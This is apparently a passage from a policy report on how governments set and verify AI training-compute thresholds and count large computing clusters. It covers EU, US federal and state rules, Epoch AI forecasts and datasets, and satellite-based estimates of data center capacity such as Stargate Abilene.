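Federal policy has since relied on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. It explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the American one. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

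Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should itself estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the compute it actually uses, in case later training takes the model over the threshold.

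The Commission accepts either of the two methods that outsiders use, counting operations or counting chip-hours. It counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. It permits an error of 30 percent, much tighter than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" estimate, but still enough to matter near the threshold. For example, the two candidate figures for Inflection-2.5, 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are within 30 percent of each other.

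The Commission's rules for what goes into the total are broader than Epoch AI's, which cover pre-training:

| Counts towards the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and red-team tests |
| Writing private synthetic training data, including text later thrown away | Synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
| Training of other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training of a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate |
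| | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |

This partly settles the question Epoch AI raised about a large model that a company uses only to generate training data for a smaller one. The compute used to generate the data counts toward the smaller model's total, but the compute used to train the larger model doesn't. If the larger model has a trillion active parameters and generates two trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, it adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to that total. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the output, it has to generate twenty trillion tokens to end up with two trillion. That adds 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold before the smaller model's training begins. The company may not have to notify regulators about the larger model if it never offers that model in the EU, since the duties apply to providers that place a model on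 the market.

If a provider changes a model after pre-training, the Commission still treats it as the same model, so it would count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, as Epoch AI does.

A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, but it cannot rely on safeguards alone, and it must comply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

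Under a second, wider duty, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. As a rough guide, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Office can therefore, in principle, obtain compute figures for many models that providers don't have to notify the Commission about. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, unless they pose systemic risk.

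Little of this information is public. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, but not a compute figure. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show which models the law places in that category, but not how much compute each one took. It is unclear whether the Commission has published it yet.

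The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers every model on Epoch AI's list of 33 that was available in the EU.

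The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set dealt with safety and security and went to companies the Commission hasn't named, reportedly including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary and had held no informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mondaq, neither set was about undeclared compute.

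### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report on each new such model when they release it and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and give state officials summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

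None of these documents has to include the model's training compute. The developer works out for itself whether it is above the threshold, and no official routinely receives the figure. The public can't be confident that a model with these documents is above the threshold, since a company may voluntarily publish them for a smaller model. The state could presumably obtain the figure in a court case, but it would first need a reason to suspect that the developer had made a mistake.

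New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. It is stricter on incidents, which large developers will have to report within 72 hours, but it doesn't appear to require them to report a compute figure either.

The tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and the two states' greatly affects which models are covered. Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list were above 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

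| Rule | Threshold | Who measures | Who receives the figure | What the public sees | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | US Commerce Department | Nothing | Revoked |
| Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second at one site | Owner | US Commerce Department | Nothing | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider | European Commission | A list of models, without figures | Enforceable since August 2026 |
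| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Nobody routinely | Safety documents, without figures | In force |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Nobody routinely | Safety documents, without figures | From January 2027 |

### Reports on computing sites

No jurisdiction appears to require operators to report a cluster because of its computing speed. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. It would have required operators of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second to check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model.

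The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their power capacity, electricity and water use, and similar measures every year. That is enough power for only a few hundred H100s, so the directive's size cutoff is far below any AI threshold. But the reports don't single out AI chips, and the EU publishes totals by country while keeping each site's figures confidential. Officials in other countries trying to find Europe's largest AI sites would learn more from Epoch AI's satellite images.

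### How regulators use public data

Regulators have used public estimates when drafting rules. The Commerce Department took its 10²⁶ threshold from Executive Order 14110, but it cited Epoch AI's survey of large models when it said the figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The survey helped the department judge how few companies the rule would affect.

The Commission used public figures to choose its guideline of 10²³ FLOP. It took eight models with roughly one billion parameters and calculated their training compute from published sizes, token counts and chip-hours. For one language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the result was 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For another, the developer had reported 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converted to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilisation. It had also considered several smaller models but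 dropped them because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The Commission could make these calculations because developers of small models still publish the numbers, but it couldn't have done so for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Public data can also help a regulator find a developer that hasn't reported. A regulator can't send a survey to a company it has never heard of, and a notification system shows only the developers that have notified. Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, with "Confident" precision, and the Commission has no notification for it. Even the low end of the estimate, about 1.7 × 10²⁵, is over the threshold. That wouldn't prove a breach, but it would justify requesting the technical documentation, which should settle the matter.

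A missing document is much easier to detect when it is supposed to be public, as the requests of August 2026 show. Anyone could see which companies had no training summary on their websites, but only the Commission can tell which companies have failed to notify it of a model, and only if it knows or suspects that the model is large enough to require notification.

### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

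A regulator needs a very different office if its threshold covers two hundred models a year rather than five. In May 2025, Epoch AI tried to forecast how many models thresholds would cover. Its forecast first projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, and draws a sample for each year.

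Three of the inputs differ between its scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 with a compute estimate | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
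| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, with the compute used in the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. The conservative scenario assumes that companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending, for example because progress disappoints them. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. Epoch AI's first versions implied implausible electricity demand in 2030, so it lowered the spending in the median and aggressive scenarios. It also compared its inputs with guesses from 13 of its own staff, but this is a weak test because they had presumably looked at the same trends.

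The forecast covers only notable models, so it is less complete at low thresholds. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. This matters less at 10²⁶ FLOP, where nearly every model is likely to attract attention.

On the median path, about ten models would have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026. Outsiders had credible estimates above that level for only three (Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), or four if GPT-4.5 used as much compute as its reported cost suggests. Growth of 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4 would also imply a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, about eight times the largest that Epoch AI lists.

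Some of that shortfall is probably real. Spending has not levelled off as the conservative scenario assumed, but GPT-5 showed that a developer with plenty of money might choose a smaller run because refinement had become a better use of its chips. The forecasting model had no input for such a choice. Secrecy must also account for some of the shortfall. Epoch AI started from the number of notable models with a compute estimate, which had grown by 18 percent a year since 2010, and developers of the largest models have since made such estimates much harder to produce.

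The Commission could come closer to a real count, because it should by now have a figure for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP placed on the EU market since August 2025. It could publish the number of models above 10²⁵ and above 10²⁶ each year without naming developers. The count would also help the Commission decide when to raise the threshold, which it has the power to do and will probably need to do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected at least 103 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

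### Confidential or public figures

The commercial objection to publishing compute is that it would show rivals how efficient a developer's methods are. EU law gives this some support, since it makes even the list of model names subject to trade secret protection. Providers may also be more candid in a confidential report to the Commission, where they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties, than on their websites.

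Security is a stronger reason to keep cluster reports private than to withhold training compute figures. Order 14110 required companies to report the location of each cluster, and its model reports covered how developers protected the training process and the finished parameters. Commerce called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A single government file containing all of it would be valuable to a thief or saboteur, while a training compute total alone, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be of little use to either.

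The main argument for publication is that outsiders can check the figures. If a developer publishes its training compute total along with the model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can recalculate the total and compare it with the hardware the company is known to have. A confidential figure gets that scrutiny only if the regulator has the staff for it, and it helps only the regulator that receives it. California regulators have no routine access to what a company tells EU regulators, even if the same model is subject to both laws.

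Keeping training compute figures private also makes regulators' work harder, because they have relied on public figures to draft rules. The US Commerce Department used Epoch AI's data to judge whom its rule would affect, and the European Commission used developers' published numbers to set its 10²³ guideline. If large developers disclose compute only in confidence, the next legislature to choose a threshold will have to use data on older models or ask for access to another government's files. Publishing total training compute after a model's release, while keeping site locations and security measures confidential, would largely avoid this problem and give up fairly little secrecy. Developers would still object, with some justification if a company's main advantage over its rivals is efficient training.

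## Counting clusters from announcements and public lists, to 2025

Outsiders counting large clusters up to 2025 had no official reports, so they had to rely on what the owners chose to publish. Owners published a fair amount, but usually to attract customers, impress investors or win a place in a ranking. The public record therefore covers record-breaking machines fairly well and most others poorly.

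### The Top500 and MLPerf

The oldest public source is the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since 1993. Owners enter voluntarily by running LINPACK, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Pilz and colleagues, whose *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the fullest count based on such sources, point out that cloud companies have little reason to take part because the test takes up engineers' time and chips that could be earning money, and a score gives competitors a good idea of the machine's size.

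Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place at 561 petaflop/s (5.61 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s), is the only machine in the top ten of TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), published in June, that belongs to a cloud company. Judging by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, Eagle has roughly 14,500 H100s. Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, had 200,000 chips of that generation by March 2025. At Eagle's score per chip, Colossus would have reached about 7.7 exaflop/s (7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), three and a half times the score of the machine now in first place. Large machines tend to score slightly lower per chip, but Colossus would still have ranked first by a wide margin. It is presumably missing from the top ten because xAI never entered it.

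LINPACK also tests the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI. It requires 64-bit numbers, while developers train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which AI chips have special circuits. Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But Eagle is nearly seven times as fast as Fugaku with 8-bit numbers, because Fugaku has no GPUs.

LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the main TOP500 list in June 2026 but came fourth on a version of the test that allows lower-precision numbers. It uses only general-purpose processors, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On the lower-precision version, it reached less than half the speed of El Capitan, a US government machine in California. SoftBank's CHIE-4, only 21st on the main list, came seventh on that version, running 24 times faster than it did on the main test.

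The ranking has become an even weaker guide to AI hardware since then. The November 2026 edition had 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the combined score of all 500 rose only 4.4 percent in six months. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to AI data centers taking most of the new hardware. The ranking's organisers seem to agree, as ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes them as saying that growth has shifted to "AI factories".

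MLPerf is a more relevant set of tests because it measures how quickly a system trains or runs standard AI models. But it is also voluntary, and few owners of very large clusters have taken part. An entry describes only the chips used in the test, which may be a small part of what the owner has.

### Announcements, news reports and model papers

Companies that ignore the rankings sometimes describe their clusters in blog posts and advertisements, often vaguely. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr said it had "thousands" of AMD's MI300X chips. Analysts have to estimate a chip count from such phrases. In 2023 AWS announced clusters of 20,000 H100s but did not make clear whether each cluster's chips were all on one campus.

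Announcement dates can be misleading too, because a company may announce a cluster before it works or months after it starts running. A company with dozens of clusters also has little to gain from describing any but the largest.

News reports and papers about AI models fill some of the gaps. For example, Pilz and colleagues used an Associated Press story to connect GPT-4 with a Microsoft cluster in Iowa. These papers can reveal a cluster only after a developer has trained a model on it, and only if the developer describes the hardware, which the leading developers now seldom do. Research firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia sell more detailed data, but they usually don't disclose their sources and methods, so even their customers can't easily check the data.

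### How Pilz and colleagues built their dataset

Pilz and colleagues tried to combine all the free sources. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country for each year. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, from which they used GPT-4o to extract cluster names and chip counts. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand.

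The researchers also used the Top500, MLPerf and Epoch AI's database of models, and two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The Top500 doesn't list how many AI chips a machine has, but it usually gives the total number of processing cores on them, so the researchers divided that total by the number of cores on each chip to get the number of chips.

To qualify, a system had to contain AI chips, stand on one campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1 percent of the speed of the largest known system. The researchers calculated speed from the chips' advertised peak, using the fastest of the 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The minimum size rose as the largest systems grew. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. A fixed minimum would have worked badly over this period, since the leading system of 2019, Summit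 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was equivalent to only about 3,500 H100s.

The study analysed fewer systems than its headline figure of 500. The team recorded 501 systems for 2019 to 2025 and 225 earlier ones. It then excluded 113 that were only planned, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be at a single site and 15 whose existence or details were too doubtful. That left 470, of which 389 had begun operating in 2019 or later. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

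Owners had reported the power requirement of only 15 percent of the systems, so the researchers estimated the others:

Peak power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead for other computing equipment × overhead for cooling and power conversion

For Colossus, the power estimate is 200,000 × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10, or about 313 megawatts. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) uses 1.82 instead of 2.03 for the first overhead, which would lower the estimate to 280 megawatts. Reported and estimated figures were closely correlated where the researchers had both.

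Cost estimates are rougher. The researchers start from public chip prices, add 64 percent for the rest of the server and 23 percent on top of that for networking, and then subtract 15 percent for a typical bulk discount. They expect the result to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 percent of cases.

### Growth in speed, power and cost

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally.

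| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Yearly growth among leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.5-fold |
| AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 1.6-fold |
| Peak power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 2.0-fold |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9-fold |

Power grew more slowly than speed because each new generation of chips did more arithmetic per watt. Overall, energy efficiency improved by about a third each year.

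At this rate, a cluster threshold soon becomes outdated. In June 2023, four months before Order 14110, the fastest system in the dataset had about a seventh of the speed that the order set as its reporting threshold, counted in 16-bit operations. By March 2025, Colossus had twice the threshold speed.

The largest company-owned systems also had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed, and this gap barely changed throughout the period. So the developers with the biggest clusters could probably have trained considerably larger models than their largest known ones if they had used a whole cluster.

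The growth rates have held up well so far. Extending them from Colossus to December 2026 gives a leading system with about a million H100e and a gigawatt of power. Colossus 2, at 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power, is close to both. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the projection starts from a single machine. But growth among the fastest systems is also the easiest to measure from announcements, since it depends only on the top ten at any time and companies like to advertise a record. A very large unannounced cluster, such as one full of Google's TPUs, could still have changed the result.

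### Company ownership and national shares

In 2019 companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing speed in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60 percent. By 2025 companies had about 80 percent and the public sector about 15 percent, with the rest in joint ownership. (These shares go by owner, not user.)

Public machines kept growing too, so most of the change came from companies buying far more hardware. The speed of the fastest public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the fastest company systems. El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Colossus.

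Clusters in the United States had about 75 percent of the recorded speed in March 2025, and clusters in China had about 15 percent. The study's totals in H100e are 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union.

The American lead over China is nearly eight to one in H100e but only about five to one in 16-bit operations, presumably because more of the chips in Chinese clusters lack a fast 8-bit mode. The study's text has "almost 9 times", which matches neither ratio.

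China's recorded share was about 20 percent in 2019, rose to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and then fell by more than half. The researchers weren't sure whether the rise was real or a result of their limited data. An official reading the dataset in early 2022 could have concluded that China was catching up quickly, when the researchers might just have found a few more of its large systems.

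### Which chips and companies are missing

Pilz and colleagues estimated the dataset's overall coverage at 10 to 20 percent by comparing it with outside estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced and how many certain companies had bought. Those estimates are also uncertain. For example, estimates of how many H100s and H200s, the H100's successor, had been produced by the end of 2024 ranged from 2.5 million to 4.5 million.

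| Chips or company | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20 to 37% |
| AMD MI300 series | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | about 12% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market | about 2% |
| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| AWS | 10% |
| Apple | 0% |

The AWS figure comes from the study's summary, but the detailed comparison by company lists no AWS chips, perhaps because the researchers excluded clusters that AWS hadn't clearly placed on one campus.

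Coverage is better for Nvidia and AMD chips because these companies sell to many customers, who often publicise their purchases. Google used its TPUs internally and had little reason to describe more than a few clusters. Chinese companies may have kept quiet to avoid attention from American regulators, especially if they had smuggled chips.

The researchers also tried to identify the hardware behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025, and found a plausible match for 12. For three of these, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, they knew about the cluster only from reports on the training run itself. For another three, the developer had a suitable cluster, but nobody had confirmed that the model was trained on it. The other six include Grok 3, GPT-4 and three of Meta's Llama models.

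The failures were concentrated among the companies a regulator would most want to know about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had trained nine of the 25 models, and the dataset had a match for only two of those nine, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and for none of Anthropic's three.

### Why uneven coverage distorts comparisons

If a dataset contained exactly 15 percent of every company's chips, its total would be far too low but each company's share would be correct. Multiplying everything by about seven would fix the total as well. When coverage differs between companies, no single multiplier works:

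Recorded ratio = true ratio × (coverage of the first company ÷ coverage of the second)

The figures for Meta and Google show how large the error can be. The dataset has 149,000 H100s for Meta and 8,000 for Google, a ratio of nearly 19 to one. In the public estimates that the researchers used as a check, Meta had about 350,000 and Google had bought about 170,000 in 2024, a ratio of about two to one. These figures exclude TPUs, Google's main AI hardware. The dataset has 95,000 TPUs, while Pilz and colleagues think Google had made more than 4 million. An official who used this dataset to list the companies able to train a very large model could have overlooked Google, one of the strongest candidates.

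Despite these gaps, Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, writes that "the overall distribution remains broadly representative". The claim is reasonable for the shift from public to company ownership. Governments tend to be more open about their machines, so the true company share is probably higher than 80 percent. If the dataset captured public capacity four times as completely as company capacity, companies would have owned about 73 percent of the total in 2019 and 96 percent in 2025, ignoring joint ownership.

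That rise would be smaller than the recorded one but still large. Better reporting alone could explain the recorded rise only if coverage of companies relative to the public sector had increased eightfold in six years. Nothing in the record suggests that companies became that much more open.

The American lead over China also looks secure, although its exact size is uncertain. At the end of 2024, the dataset covered 20 percent of China's total 16-bit computing speed, as estimated by the market research firm IDC. This share includes many Chinese entries that give a total speed without saying which chips produce it. Those entries are left out of the counts by chip or company, which is why the share can be this high even though those counts include almost none of the Nvidia chips made for China and no Tencent chips.

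The researchers found no similar total for the United States. If the dataset covered 10 percent of American capacity, the true American lead in 16-bit operations would be about ten to one, twice what the dataset shows. If it covered 30 percent, the lead would be a little over three to one. American systems make up most of the dataset, so their coverage is probably close to the overall 10 to 20 percent, and the recorded lead is more likely too small than too large.

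The figures are much less stable for smaller countries. One more cluster of 25,000 H100s would have raised the European Union's recorded total by half. The data are not broadly representative of individual companies or types of chip, and Pilz and colleagues chose not to analyse them in that way.

### Why the Chinese entries are anonymous

The public version of the dataset omits names and links for systems in China and Hong Kong, and it rounds their values to one significant figure. The researchers also withheld their method for finding these systems. Epoch AI explains that this protects the public sources and makes owners less likely to remove information. It may give trusted researchers the full data on request.

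A source may disappear once foreign analysts draw attention to it. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted foreign access to some databases partly because American think tank studies had alarmed officials. According to Bloomberg, the studies used public Chinese sources to examine sensitive subjects such as cooperation between the military and private organisations. The Journal named CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, among the think tanks involved. CSET confirmed receiving notice of changes to its access to a large Chinese academic database that March. CSET researchers wrote in TIME that the restrictions also affected contracts, patents and official statistics.

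This evidence is indirect, since the newspaper relied on unnamed people and the databases weren't lists of computing clusters. But Pilz and colleagues also cite cases of Chinese web pages being redacted or replaced with malware after public reports used them. Owners of Chinese supercomputers also had a more concrete reason for caution, because the United States placed several supercomputing centers and manufacturers under trade restrictions in 2019 and 2021. In 2022 China stopped submitting new systems to the Top500.

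The Chinese supercomputer LineShine ended that silence in 2026 when it entered the TOP500 in first place. Its owner may have felt it had less to lose from American attention because its processors are Chinese. China still had only 18 systems in the November edition, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

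Greater secrecy hadn't clearly reduced the dataset's coverage of China by early 2025. The number of Chinese systems added each year fell in 2021 and 2022 but had risen again by 2024. By IDC's estimate, coverage fell from 14 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2023, then rose to 20 percent in 2024.

But anonymity makes the entries much less useful to a regulator. Rounding makes a cluster of 14,900 chips appear as 10,000 and one of 15,000 appear as 20,000. Any speed between 9.5 × 10¹⁹ and 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s becomes 10²⁰, so nobody could tell whether a cluster in that range was above the threshold in Order 14110. Without a name or a link, outsiders also can't check an entry or see whether another list includes the same machine. Anonymizing the entries seems reasonable if the alternative is losing the sources, but readers have to take the Chinese figures largely on trust.

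Epoch AI later renamed the dataset from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters" because many of the systems do other work or lack the networking for demanding AI jobs. It has deprecated the dataset and directs users to a newer database that relies partly on satellite images. The older dataset is still useful for the history of AI computing from 2019 to early 2025, particularly for the many systems too small for the newer database.

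## Counting data centers from satellite images, permits and chip sales, 2025 to 2026

The newer database, now called AI Data Centers, opened in November 2025 with 13 large sites, all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites held about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered by then. Analysts measure the cooling equipment at each site from overhead images and work out how many chips it could cool.

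### Finding a site

The search usually starts with a written source, such as a company announcement, news story or social media post. The New York Times, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only the county, the analysts looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

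From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except for the equipment outside. Its cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. The site also needs a substation, which in the United States is typically an open grey slab with transformers and cables on it. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

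Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to see when builders clear the land or put on a roof. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a regulator could probably afford regular images of every site in the database.

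Permits provide details that satellite images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and some applications also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly install much less. An analyst who only added up generator capacity could therefore greatly underestimate a site's power capacity.

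### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the operator expects the servers to use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The analysts then calculate:

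IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless they have better information, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

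At one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 211.7 megawatts at the industry's usual conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons per minute.

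The next step is harder because no satellite can see the chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

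If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it installed, the analysts infer them from estimates of what each company was buying, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, they would assume that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google site from early 2026 uses a mix of two TPU generations.

A wrong guess about the chips can cause a large error even if the power figure is correct. Amazon's New Carlisle data center has about 790 H100e per megawatt, while Stargate Abilene, which uses newer Nvidia chips, has about 1,240. Someone who assumed New Carlisle had the same chips as Abilene would overstate its compute by more than half.

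Sometimes a company discloses the number of chips, and the analysts can use it to estimate power, rather than the reverse. They trust that estimate more than one based on cooling, but they can't often make it.

### Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, has eight buildings of equal capacity. The notes to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* say that Crusoe, the site's developer, disclosed a figure of 50,000 Blackwell chips per building. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's, and each chip peaks at about 5.04 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. So for one building:

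50,000 × 5.04 × 10¹⁵ = 2.52 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

2.52 × 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 127,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for every chip and its supporting equipment. Eight buildings total 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports of the site's capacity and others from the cooling and chip calculations. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. The analysts chose 147, which they considered the most trustworthy and consistent, though it is near the bottom of the range. It would give the whole site about 1.18 gigawatts, close to the planned total of about 1.2 gigawatts listed by Cleanview, a commercial tracker of energy and data center projects.

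The analysts also have to decide when each building began operating, and the evidence for this is less clear. They date Building 1 to 26 September 2025 because an image from that day showed finished equipment and many neatly parked cars, and because Crusoe announced four days later that the first phase was live. Building 2 still had construction machinery around it, so they used a December date from a state filing.

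Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but on 22 April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were in operation, which is only enough for two buildings. Epoch AI now gives 23 May as the start date for Buildings 3 and 4. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* had put the site's current capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, about right for four buildings but apparently twice what was running. A building with working chips looks much the same from outside as one where electrical work is still under way.

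Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 each. It gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI counts them as operational from 1 November because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 had needed about seven more months. That is a reasonable guess, but a quarter of the site's listed capacity depends on it.

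### Accuracy and the Fairwater error

Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 megawatts, that is a range of about 710 to 1,400 megawatts. Most public estimates of a model's training compute are much more uncertain.

The evidence for the claim is limited. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. The analysts haven't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where they learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and elsewhere its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But the errors were larger before the analysts adjusted the model using the same reference data. A fairer test would use sites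 that weren't used in the adjustment.

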